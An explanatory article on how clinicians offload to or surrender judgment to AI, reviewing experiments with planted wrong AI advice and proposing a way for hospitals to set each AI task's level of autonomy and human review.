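# Cognitive offloading and cognitive surrender in healthcare: how much autonomy to give AI in clinical and administrative tasks

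## Offloading, surrender and levels of autonomy

Clinicians, hospitals and health insurers use artificial intelligence (AI) for a growing range of work, from writing up appointments to suggesting diagnoses. Cognitive offloading means using an AI's answer while still thinking about the case, and cognitive surrender means adopting the answer with little or no thought. A system's level of autonomy describes whether the institution lets it act by itself or requires somebody to approve first. How people use an AI's answers and how much autonomy it has are separate questions, though people often treat them as one, and a hospital can get one right and the other wrong.

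Cognitive offloading and cognitive surrender already matter in ordinary practice. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports on a West Health-Gallup Center survey of 1,007 clinicians. In the past year, 89% had used AI for work, but only 20% had received any formal training in it. Primary care doctors used it most often to gather information about medications (78%).

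Suppose a family doctor has a tool that lists drug interactions and drafts treatment plans for her to sign. In the morning, she wants to give an elderly man an antibiotic, and the tool lists a bleeding risk because the antibiotic strengthens the effect of warfarin, a blood thinner. She checks the list against his chart and finds a cardiologist's letter showing that he stopped taking warfarin in the spring, so the warning no longer applies. But his last blood test shows weak kidneys, so she lowers the antibiotic dose. Late in the afternoon, when she is running forty minutes behind, the tool drafts a plan for another patient with a new drug, a dose and a follow-up date. She signs it without reading it, so she doesn't know whether the plan is good.

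### Cognitive offloading and cognitive surrender

In the morning, the doctor was using cognitive offloading. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines this as using physical action to change what a task requires of the mind, so that the task takes less mental effort. Its examples include tilting your head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone to remind you of an appointment. The definition doesn't require AI or treat offloading as a failing. People offload when they believe an outside aid will serve them better than their own abilities, but that belief is not always right, according to a summary of the work by the science news site Technology Networks.

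For clinical work, it is more useful to define offloading more narrowly, as handing a defined part of a mental task to a tool while continuing to reason and using the result in that reasoning. General practice trainees in Germany described something close to this in the interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*. Many worked out their own possible diagnoses first, then used AI to challenge or extend the list.

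Signing without reading is different in kind from offloading. It is an example of what Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, called cognitive surrender, in which a person stops constructing an answer and adopts the AI's as their own, with little or no scrutiny. To explain how this happens, they proposed Tri-System Theory, which extends a familiar two-system model from psychology. System 1 is fast intuition, such as recognising shingles at a glance, and System 2 is slow deliberation, such as working out why a patient's sodium is low. Intuition usually goes first, and deliberation starts when something conflicts or seems uncertain. Shaw and Nave added System 3, which is reasoning that an AI system performs outside the brain.

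The theory describes offloading and surrender as different routes through these systems. In offloading, the person first considers the case using intuition or deliberation, then asks System 3 for help and combines the AI's contribution with their own reasoning before acting. Our doctor had a patient and a drug in mind, got the list, and then worked out how it applied to him. In surrender, the person has a brief intuitive response to the case and passes it straight to System 3, which returns a finished answer. They may check intuitively that the answer "looks about right", but they never deliberate. Shaw and Nave also described an extreme route, autopilot, in which the person adopts the AI's output without using intuition or deliberation, and mixed routes in which people check an answer and then adopt or reject it.

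They propose that surrender happens because doubt normally prompts deliberation, and a fluent, confident answer gives a reader little to doubt. They expect surrender to be more likely under time pressure, on complex tasks, and among people who know little about the subject or trust AI highly.

The distinction between cognitive offloading and cognitive surrender doesn't depend on Shaw and Nave's theory of System 3. It requires only that we can ask whether the clinician deliberated at all before acting on the AI's output. The theory is open to question. Shaw and Nave treat System 3 as an active participant in thinking, where a sceptic might see an unusually good reference book, and they acknowledge that the older two-system picture is simplistic and contested. People in their experiments often adopted a chatbot's wrong answers, but the experiments used reasoning puzzles and did not involve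 patients.

Other writers define offloading differently, which causes some confusion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, uses "offloading" for delegating rote retrieval and administrative work, and "cognitive outsourcing" for delegating clinical reasoning. The review sorts cases by the kind of task, while Shaw and Nave sort them by what the person is doing, so they can classify the same case differently. A doctor who signs an insurance form unread has delegated administrative work, so the review would count this as harmless offloading, although nobody has looked at the form. A doctor who asks an AI for alternative diagnoses and then challenges each one has delegated some clinical reasoning, which the review would count as outsourcing, although the doctor is still thinking hard.

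*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* offers a more practical way to distinguish offloading from surrender. A clinician can hand recall, detection or ranking to a machine and still be responsible for judging whether the output is accurate, well supported and applicable to this patient. The paper calls giving up that judgment "metacognitive offloading", which is very close to surrender. For example, a doctor may use the tool to list every drug interaction, provided she still checks whether the list fits the patient's chart.

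Surrender is hard to detect because it leaves little trace in the answer. A signed plan looks the same whether or not the signer read it. Researchers therefore rely on indirect signs, such as response time. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3.2 million interactions on an online mathematics platform. It compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with interactive graph problems, which are much harder to paste. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' time on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. On a related placement test, response times showed a similar but smaller divergence when students worked unsupervised, and none when they were supervised. This is good evidence about a population of students, but response time would be weaker evidence about a single doctor, who may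 approve a plan quickly because she has seen many like it.

### How surrender differs from automation bias

Automation bias, an older term, is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the system did not flag. Many papers on clinical AI use it more loosely for anything that resembles over-reliance. Acting on wrong advice is an error of commission, and overlooking a problem because no alert appeared is an error of omission. According to *Beyond Time Saved*, a paper on AI-written clinical notes, a study of prescribing software found that clinicians given wrong automated advice made an error of commission in about 5% of cases, dropping a correct initial judgement.

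Those clinicians had thought about the prescription and reached the right answer, then dropped it in favour of the software's answer. In surrender, the person may never form an independent judgement. Shaw and Nave say that automation bias concerns specific errors in response to automated tools, whereas surrender is a broader habit of dependence in which deliberate thinking stops. Surrender can therefore occur when the AI is right. The doctor surrendered even if the afternoon plan was sound, in which case she made no error of either kind.

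The boundary between automation bias and surrender is not sharp, since some definitions of automation bias include accepting advice without sufficient verification, which would cover most surrender too. The distinction is still useful because the two problems call for different remedies. A clinician who weighs the evidence but trusts the machine too much needs better information about when it fails, which won't help a clinician who doesn't read it.

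### Four levels of autonomy

Offloading and surrender describe what happens in a clinician's mind, while the level of autonomy describes how far the AI can act without a person. Four levels are enough for most healthcare purposes.

| Level | What the AI does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Advises | Decides and acts |
| 2 | Prepares an action | Approves, changes or rejects it before it takes effect |
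| 3 | Acts | Reviews afterwards |
| 4 | Acts, and calls a person only when its rules say so | Sets the rules beforehand and handles the cases the AI passes on |

The drug-interaction list is a level 1 tool because it only gives the doctor information, and nothing happens to the patient until she writes a prescription. Her draft treatment plan is at level 2 because it takes effect when she signs it. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Education* (Hayes, 2026) describes another level 2 case, a CT scan of the arteries in the lungs. The scanner's software presets the scan parameters, and a radiographer reviews them before anything reaches the patient. In this scenario, the radiographer notices that the patient has impaired kidneys, reduces the dose of contrast (the dye that makes blood vessels visible) and records the change.

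Hayes also describes imaging systems that update work queues before any human review. This is level 3 if someone later checks the queue and can correct it. UpDoc, which the physician Rajiva Gupta discusses in the Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, is an example of level 4. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared it in 2025, and it gives insulin-dose instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. Clinicians set the targets and limits within which the system can issue an instruction, withhold one, or direct the patient to seek help. Passing a case to a person in this way is called escalation.

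The levels of autonomy don't measure how capable the AI is. Hayes, crediting the computer scientist Andrew Ng, points out that the model supplies the capability, while autonomy comes from the system around it, which includes memory, planning, access to other software and control over the order of tasks. One hospital could use a model to suggest insulin doses to a nurse (level 1), and another could let the same model send doses to patients (level 4).

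Scales of this kind come from engineering. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Fully autonomous machines were not yet feasible for such work, but intermediate levels of automation could provide some of the benefits. Their ten-level list runs from full human control to full computer control. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) developed the idea into a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. They also observed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, which applies directly to medicine.

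The four-step scale simplifies this work. A product that collects test results unprompted, ranks them and then waits for approval before ordering a drug has a different level for each function. An arrangement in which the AI acts after ten minutes unless somebody objects falls between levels 2 and 3. Placing the levels on a single line also implies that more automation must mean less human control, which critics of the ten-level list dispute. Jamieson and Skraaning, drawing on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of industrial process control, judged models of this type to be of "questionable predictive value", so one should not expect any such scale to predict how well people and machines will perform together. The scale is good for stating who may do what, and when, but a claim that level 2 is safer than level 3 for some task needs separate evidence.

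### Why these are two separate scales

Surrender is a state of the person and autonomy is a property of the arrangement, so either can change without the other. Shaw and Nave's study shows this most clearly. Participants could consult a chatbot or ignore it, and they typed every answer themselves. Surrender occurred even though this is level 1, the lowest level of autonomy at which an AI does anything.

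The consequences are more serious at level 2 because the institution is relying on the reviewer. If a clinic requires a doctor to approve every AI-drafted plan, and the doctors approve them all unread, the AI is supervised in name only. Every error in a draft reaches the patient, just as it would if the system acted alone. This may well be worse than a properly designed level 4 system, which has limits on what it may do and rules for calling a person. The clinic may never have built those limits and rules because it expected the doctors to catch errors.

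This difference matters to patients. In the West Health-Gallup survey of 5,330 American adults that Thompson reported, 56% said they would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if their doctor could change or override them. Only 9% would want AI making medical decisions without a doctor's review. The 56% presumably assumed that their doctor would read the AI's output before accepting it.

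High autonomy, for its part, does not imply that anyone has stopped thinking. A clinician who sets a patient's insulin targets, decides how far the dose may move and specifies when the system must stop has reasoned about the case, only earlier. Level 4 can be a considered choice for a suitable task, and the choice depends chiefly on the stakes, meaning how much harm an error would do. (Surrender remains possible here too: the clinician may accept the default limits without looking at them.)

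This helps with an awkward concession in Shaw and Nave's account, that surrender is "not inherently irrational". They say that deferring to a statistically superior system may be the best thing a person can do when a problem involves probabilities, risk assessment or very large amounts of data. Hayes goes further and argues that people working in medical imaging should consider what level of surrender is appropriate. Both seem right that a doctor who reworked every calculation by hand would sometimes make patients worse off. But the case for deferring depends on knowing that the system is better on cases like the one at hand. A doctor signing at the end of a long afternoon usually hasn't checked that, and Shaw and Nave warn that people may not know when or why they have deferred. An institution is much better placed to decide whether deference is justified, because it can test the system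 on its own patients, choose which cases the system may handle, and write down the limits.

The scales are separate, but a change on one can affect the other. The user of a stand-alone tool has to ask a question and read a reply, which gives them an obvious moment to stop and think. Hayes argues that systems which carry out several steps in sequence remove many of those moments, and that practitioners may then defer more, however good the underlying model is. Hayes, who works at a company that sells medical training, bases this argument on how such systems work and offers no measurements of surrender in imaging departments, but the argument is plausible. Moving a task from level 1 to level 2 may also change how carefully a hospital's staff read.

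## Experiments on accepting wrong AI answers

Cognitive surrender is hard to detect from an answer alone, but a person who checks an AI's advice should catch at least some of its errors. Researchers have therefore planted errors in the advice and counted how often people followed the wrong advice. Their subjects have included members of the public solving puzzles and doctors reading scans or diagnosing written cases.

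### Shaw and Nave's three experiments

Shaw and Nave gave people seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents. It costs 5 cents, and anyone who adds up the two prices can see that 10 cents is wrong.

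Some participants could use a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on the survey page. They didn't know that Shaw and Nave controlled its accuracy through hidden instructions. For each question, the chatbot randomly gave either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short, confident explanation. On any other subject, it behaved normally.

Study 1 involved 359 people in a university laboratory. The 121 who had no chatbot answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% right when its answer was wrong. These averages include the questions on which people did not consult the chatbot, nearly half of the total. When they consulted it, they followed its correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

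Having the chatbot also raised participants' average self-rated confidence to 77.0 out of 100, 11.7 points above the group without it, although about half of its answers were wrong. Participants who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident than those who received fewer, which suggests that few noticed how unreliable the chatbot was.

In Study 2, Shaw and Nave gave about half of 485 participants only 30 seconds per question. Everyone had the chatbot except on one randomly placed question, where accuracy was 46.9% without the time limit and 32.6% with it. Participants with the limit consulted the chatbot about as often as the others and followed its wrong advice about as often (72.3% against 74.6%). But when people consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer, the share who rejected it and found the right one was 6.2% with the limit, about 12 points lower than without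 it. Some of that difference may come from timeouts, which Shaw and Nave counted as wrong answers.

Under the time limit, participants who used the chatbot at least twice answered 71.3% of questions correctly when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. Those who used it once or never answered 34.0% correctly overall. Participants chose how much to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

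Study 3 tested whether payment and feedback would make people more careful with a chatbot's advice. About half of the 450 online participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed its correct advice slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. Even so, they followed wrong advice more often than they rejected it. Because the same people received both the money and the feedback, the study can't separate their effects.

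Shaw and Nave then combined the three studies with a small online repeat of the first, for a total of 1,372 people and 9,593 trials, where a trial is one person answering one question. When people consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they followed it 73.2% of the time. They rejected it but still answered wrongly 7.1% of the time, and rejected it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time. The 19.7% is their catch rate, the share of the AI's errors that a person detects and corrects. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice, while those who enjoyed hard thinking or did well on a two-minute reasoning test were less likely to.

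### When AI access helps on average

In Study 1, people with the chatbot scored 25.2 points higher than the unaided group when it was right and 14.3 points lower when it was wrong. Whether access helped overall therefore depends on how often the AI is right. If *a* is the share of questions on which it is right, the average score with AI is 71.0*a* + 31.5(1 − *a*). Access makes no difference when this equals the unaided score:

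71.0*a* + 31.5(1 − *a*) = 45.8

This gives an *a* of about 0.36, so AI access raised average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 36% of the time. Even a chatbot that was wrong on half the questions would have raised the average, to about 51%.

That threshold is low, which supports the view that deferring to an AI can be sensible. But the average gain includes losses on questions the AI gets wrong. Suppose the AI is right on 900 questions out of 1,000. People working alone would get about 458 right, and people with the AI about 670. Compared with working alone, people with the AI gain about 227 correct answers on the 900 questions it gets right and lose about 14 on the 100 it gets wrong.

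In a puzzle test, every mistake is equally bad, so avoiding 227 errors while adding 14 new ones is an excellent result. It might not be in medicine, where some errors do much more harm than others. If the new errors were on average about 16 times as harmful as the avoided ones, the benefit would disappear. This could happen if an AI were reliable on common, minor complaints but tended to miss rare emergencies.

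The 36% figure also depends on how well people do without help. In Study 3, participants with payment and feedback got 64.2% right on their own, 81.0% when they had the chatbot and it was right, and 45.5% when it was wrong. The same calculation puts their break-even point at about 53%. For the other participants, who got only 42.4% right on their own, it was about 31%. These figures are rough because each person answered only one question without the chatbot. People who are good at a task have more to lose from bad advice and less to gain from good advice. An experienced specialist would need a much better AI than the participants in Study 1 did, so 36% is not a suitable standard for a hospital.

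### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed a new AI product had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had simulated the product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

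Those radiologists saw a suggestion on every image, whereas doctors who use a chatbot can usually choose whether to consult it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to look at ChatGPT's recommendation for each. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

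Three physicians graded the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and doctors with flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% in the group with flawed advice. That group's advice contained errors in only half of its cases. If both groups did equally well on the other half, the gap on the cases with errors was about twice as large as these averages suggest.

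This is strong evidence that wrong advice can mislead trained doctors who are free to ignore it. It doesn't show that a chatbot with errors is worse than no chatbot, because every doctor in the trial had access to one. Nor does it show that the course was useless, as Sánchez points out, because there was no untrained group for comparison. (In a later trial with 72 doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, cues about the chatbot's reliability raised scores by 7.6 points.)

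Experience seems to help, but how much varies widely between studies. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested 20 radiology residents (doctors training in the specialty). Each read reports of 15 invented breast cases with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Every case had two versions, one with a sound estimate and one with an estimate 33 to 80 percentage points higher or lower. The residents then chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan. The table compares their results with those of Dratsch's radiologists.

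| Clinicians | Task | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch) | Rate a mammogram | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists (Dratsch) | Rate a mammogram | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists (Dratsch) | Rate a mammogram | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Early-stage residents (Dusunceli Atman and colleagues) | Choose the next step | 77.3% | 45.3% |
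| Advanced residents (Dusunceli Atman and colleagues) | Choose the next step | 90.7% | 89.3% |

In both studies, the less experienced clinicians lost more accuracy. The early-stage residents did especially badly on the cancer cases, where they chose the right next step 92.0% of the time with a sound estimate and 48.0% with a misleading one. But the advanced residents lost almost no accuracy, while Dratsch's very experienced radiologists lost more than a third of theirs. It's unlikely that the advanced residents did better because they were more skilled.

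The difference is probably due to how easily participants could tell that the AI was wrong. The residents read a description that already stated the findings, so a low risk estimate beside an alarming description would have looked odd to anyone who knew the subject. On a five-point scale, the advanced residents' median confidence in the AI fell from 5 for sound estimates to 1 for misleading ones, while the early-stage residents' fell only from 4 to 3. Dratsch's radiologists had to judge the images themselves, and ten correct suggestions had given them a reason to trust the system. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more when advice is harder to verify, which fits this explanation. However, each group had only ten residents, so the advanced residents' near-perfect resistance may be partly due to chance.

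The same review describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations lowered accuracy well below what participants achieved without AI. Neither the Pakistani trial nor the study of residents included this comparison with unaided clinicians. The review also reports that junior professionals and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* cites a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed a chatbot's wrong answers to clinical scenarios.

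Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which doctors deferred noticeably more to AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. The researchers had expected this of laypeople but were surprised to see it so clearly in experienced clinicians.

In all of these experiments the AI gave a wrong answer, but clinicians can also err because the AI flagged nothing. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. The result still matters for any clinic that uses AI to decide where clinicians should look, because when a prompt is missing, the reader has no AI suggestion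 to question.

### Evidence from real patients

The main evidence on the other side is *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a trial of a chatbot called PreA with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. One group of patients talked to PreA alone before their appointment, a second did so with help from staff, and a third saw the specialist without using it. PreA asked patients about their symptoms and history, then wrote a report for the specialist with up to three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and suggested tests.

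Tao and colleagues worried that specialists would adopt the chatbot's conclusions without thinking. To look for signs of this, they tested whether a classifier could tell specialists' notes about PreA patients from their notes about other patients. It did little better than chance, with an F1 score (a standard measure of classification accuracy) of 0.57. Separate comparisons of history-taking, examinations, diagnoses, tests and treatment plans also found no significant differences. The researchers took this as compelling evidence that the specialists weren't directly adopting the chatbot's content.

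The result is evidence against wholesale copying, but copying would have been difficult. The researchers had the specialists read the report on the patient's phone to stop them from pasting it into their notes. A doctor could still have accepted a diagnosis from the report without further thought and typed it up in the usual style. If the doctor would have reached the same diagnosis anyway, the note would look the same whether or not the doctor had thought about it.

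Other results from the trial are compatible with considerable reliance on PreA. The specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report. Of the 72 who found PreA useful for their decisions, 63 named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features. PreA's report agreed with the specialist's notes on the diagnosis in 66.7% of cases and disagreed in fewer than 6%. In the rest, the specialist had left no note to compare, so the two agreed in more than nine in ten of the cases that could be compared. A good chatbot and a careful doctor would also agree most of the time, so this isn't evidence of surrender. To settle the question, the researchers would have needed to identify the cases in which PreA was wrong and check what the specialists did.

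*Black Box Warning*, a paper on chatbots in infectious-disease medicine, cites an older study of computer-read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), in which the errors arose in ordinary care. Clinicians accepted the computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment. That acceptance rate is far below the 79.8% in Shaw and Nave's first study, but electrocardiograms are so common that it still amounts to a lot of patients.

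### Does following wrong advice amount to surrender?

People sometimes agree with a wrong AI because they would have made the same mistake without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but the doctors saw its suggestions in about half of them. The AI's main suggestion was wrong in 98 consultations, and these were its own mistakes rather than errors planted for the study.

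When doctors could see the wrong suggestion, their first diagnosis matched it 56.9% of the time. When they couldn't see it, their first diagnosis matched it anyway 40.4% of the time. Most of the agreement, in other words, may have had nothing to do with following advice. The adjusted difference between the two conditions was 17.0 points, but the study was too small to rule out zero. (Access to the assistant still improved the doctors' overall accuracy. One of the authors' listed affiliations is the company that makes it.)

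The same problem affects Shaw and Nave's headline figure, because their chatbot's wrong answer was always the one that people were likely to think of themselves. Participants without a chatbot got 54.2% of the questions wrong. A better measure of the harm is the fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%, or 14.3 points across all questions. People consulted the chatbot on about 53% of the questions where it was wrong. If it had no effect on the questions where they didn't consult it, then it turned a right answer into a wrong one in roughly 27 of every 100 consultations where it was wrong. In most of the others, people would probably have been wrong without it. They may have surrendered in those cases too, but doing so didn't lower their accuracy.

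Someone who changes their answer to match the AI's may still have thought about the question. Shaw and Nave classed every case of following wrong advice as surrender, but they inferred this from people's answers and didn't observe their thinking. Someone could have considered the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing, which would be an error of judgement and closer to automation bias than to surrender as the theory defines it. Wrong advice from people can have the same effect. Sánchez cites an experiment in which identical wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert.

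Study 3 offers the best evidence that many participants weren't trying very hard. Payment and feedback more than doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong advice, though neither taught them how to solve the puzzles. Many people must have been able to catch errors they would otherwise have accepted. But the feedback also revealed that the chatbot was sometimes wrong, so some of the improvement may reflect lower trust rather than greater effort. Surrender plausibly explains much of what Shaw and Nave observed, but 73.2% is better read as an upper limit on surrender in those trials than as a measurement of it.

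The planted error rates are another reason for caution. The AI was wrong about half the time in Shaw and Nave's experiments, in three of the six cases in the Pakistani trial, and on 12 of the 40 test images in Dratsch's. No hospital would knowingly buy a system that made so many errors, so these rates exaggerate the total harm a real system would do. But they don't necessarily exaggerate the chance that a clinician will follow any particular wrong answer. People who see many errors have many chances to become suspicious, while a clinician whose AI has been right for weeks has had few and may be less ready for the next mistake. None of these experiments lasted long enough to test this.

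Finally, the experiments tested people on puzzles, so the results may not apply to patient care. In an interview for *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026), Shaw described the experiments as a clean demonstration, not a complete map of how people use AI. The three studies support one another, but they share a research team, a type of puzzle and a chatbot. Clinicians have years of training and know that a patient may suffer if they are wrong, which should make them more careful than people answering survey questions. But a diagnosis may take as much work to check as to make, whereas anyone can check the price of a ball with simple arithmetic.

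Doctors can also reject correct advice. Medical Economics reports that in roughly 75% of studies, people distrusted and overrode algorithms even after hearing that the algorithm was more accurate, and that this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. This is consistent with the trials of wrong advice, since the same doctor can reject good advice on one case and accept bad advice on the next. To judge its reviewers, a hospital therefore has to know which of the AI's answers were wrong, not just how often the reviewers disagreed with it. Shaw told Dolan that he and Nave plan to take their own work into medical settings next.

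## How to choose the level of autonomy for a task

A hospital that buys an AI system has to decide how much the system may do without a person. A single level of autonomy rarely works for the whole system, because it may do several tasks, and an error in one can be far more harmful than an error in another. The following procedure sets the level for each task separately.

1. Split the job into separate tasks.
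2. List what can go wrong in each.
3. Judge how severe each error would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and how long people would have to notice it.
4. Measure the AI's error rate on local cases.
5. Measure the reviewers' catch rate.
6. Compare the results with present care, including delay or no care.
7. Choose a level.
8. Set the conditions for changing it.

Pan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, propose a similar sequence for hospitals. They acknowledge that they have no evidence yet on how it affects patients.

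### Tasks, errors and stakes

Suppose a cancer clinic has an AI system that books follow-up visits and drafts chemotherapy doses. In Pan and colleagues' scheme, the AI may book the visits by itself within set rules, but only a physician may decide a chemotherapy dose. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) divides the work more finely and classifies each combination of task and action. It would classify warning that a dose looks too high separately from entering a lower one, even if the same model did both.

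The list of possible errors should include omissions, which are easy to forget. Pan and colleagues describe a fluent summary of a breathless patient's history that leaves out a recent change of medication. *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), suggests setting the probability of a software failure to 1 at this stage, because there is no broad agreement on how to estimate it. The team then assumes that the error will happen and asks how it would affect the patient. This stops people from dismissing a severe error as unlikely before anyone has measured how often it occurs.

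The harm from an AI error also depends on how long people have to notice and correct it. If the AI books a scan for the wrong week, the patient or the clinic may spot the mistake within days and rebook, but nobody can take back a chemotherapy drug after the infusion. The IMDRF framework *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) similarly notes that when a disease progresses quickly, the user may have no time to reflect on the software's output, whereas a slower disease gives them a chance to detect a wrong recommendation.

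### Measuring the AI, the reviewers and present care

The error rate a vendor reports for its AI may not hold in another hospital. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), a study of AI models that read brain scans, points out that decisions based on a model's probabilities change when the mix of cases changes. A model developed where one patient in five has a tumour may report too many tumours in a clinic where one in a hundred does. The hospital therefore needs to test the AI on a sample of its own cases, using correct answers from clinicians who haven't seen the AI's output. Gupta argued in the Hindustan Times that India should automate low-risk administration first and expand clinical uses only after testing and audit on Indian patients.

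To measure the catch rate, the hospital can plant known errors among real drafts, count how many the reviewers correct, and remove the rest before they reach a patient. It should also count how often reviewers change an output that was right. The test has to take place in ordinary working conditions, because a catch rate from a quiet training session would be a poor guide to a busy clinic. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality research, warns that people over-rely on automation more under time pressure or a high workload, and that clinicians may check AI output less carefully because the tool is supposed to save them effort. Catch rates can be very low. In Shaw and Nave's study, participants corrected only about a fifth of the chatbot's errors.

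The next comparison is with what happens to patients now. If people wait four months for a specialist, an AI that is wrong in 2% of cases may do less harm than the wait. But almost any system seems good compared with no care at all, and a health service could use this argument to excuse a permanently worse standard for poor patients. Gupta warned against AI-only care for people who can't afford a doctor. A fairer comparison would include other uses of the same money, such as hiring nurses.

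Where clinicians already do the task, the team should also know how well the AI does alone. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) proposes comparing the combined performance of human and AI with that of whichever performs better alone. If doctors are right 90% of the time, the AI 94% and the two together 92%, the combination is more accurate than the doctors alone but less accurate than the AI alone. Di Santi and Florida have tested their measures only in a simulation.

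### Choosing a level and changing it later

Level 4 suits tasks whose errors are easy to correct, or on which local tests have shown a very low error rate within clear limits. Level 3 is enough if a later review can still undo most of the harm. If it can't, someone should approve each case beforehand (level 2), provided reviewers catch enough errors for their approval to be useful. If reviewers miss too many, the AI should only advise (level 1), and the clinician should reach an answer before seeing the AI's.

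Before the system goes live, the hospital should write down what would change its level of autonomy, while nobody yet has a stake in keeping it running. Pan and colleagues would restrict the AI further when a patient becomes unstable, when data are missing, or when the case falls outside the uses the hospital has validated. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* adds that a change in a patient's condition can make a system unsuitable for that patient even when the system itself is unchanged. It calls for explicit criteria for narrowing, renewing or ending the AI's authority.

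A software update or a fall in the catch rate should prompt new tests. Di Santi and Florida also recommend periodically testing people with the AI switched off to see whether their own ability has declined. A few serious errors may justify lowering the level of autonomy at once, but raising it takes many more cases.

### When reviewing every case pays

The choice between level 2 and a higher level depends on whether a person should check every case. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share *p* of cases, and each uncorrected error causes harm *h*. Without review, the expected harm per case is *p·h*.

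A reviewer who catches a share *d* of the errors reduces this to *p*(1 − *d*)*h*. But review has a cost *c* per case, which includes staff time and any harm from delay. The reviewer may also wrongly override a share *f* of the correct outputs, each time doing harm *k*. Correct outputs make up 1 − *p* of all cases, so wrong overrides add (1 − *p*)·*f·k* per case. Review pays when the total with it is smaller than the total without it:

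*p*(1 − *d*)*h* + *c* + (1 − *p*)·*f·k* < *p·h*

This simplifies to:

*p·d·h* > *c* + (1 − *p*)·*f·k*

The left side is the harm that review prevents, and the right side is the burden of review. The examples in this table use invented figures, with *f* set to zero.

| | Booking | Chemotherapy dose, careful review | Chemotherapy dose, surrender |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI error rate (*p*) | 2% | 2% | 2% |
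| Harm per error (*h*) | $40 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Catch rate (*d*) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Cost of review per case (*c*) | $2 | $30 | $30 |
| Harm prevented per case | $0.64 | $1,600 | $400 |
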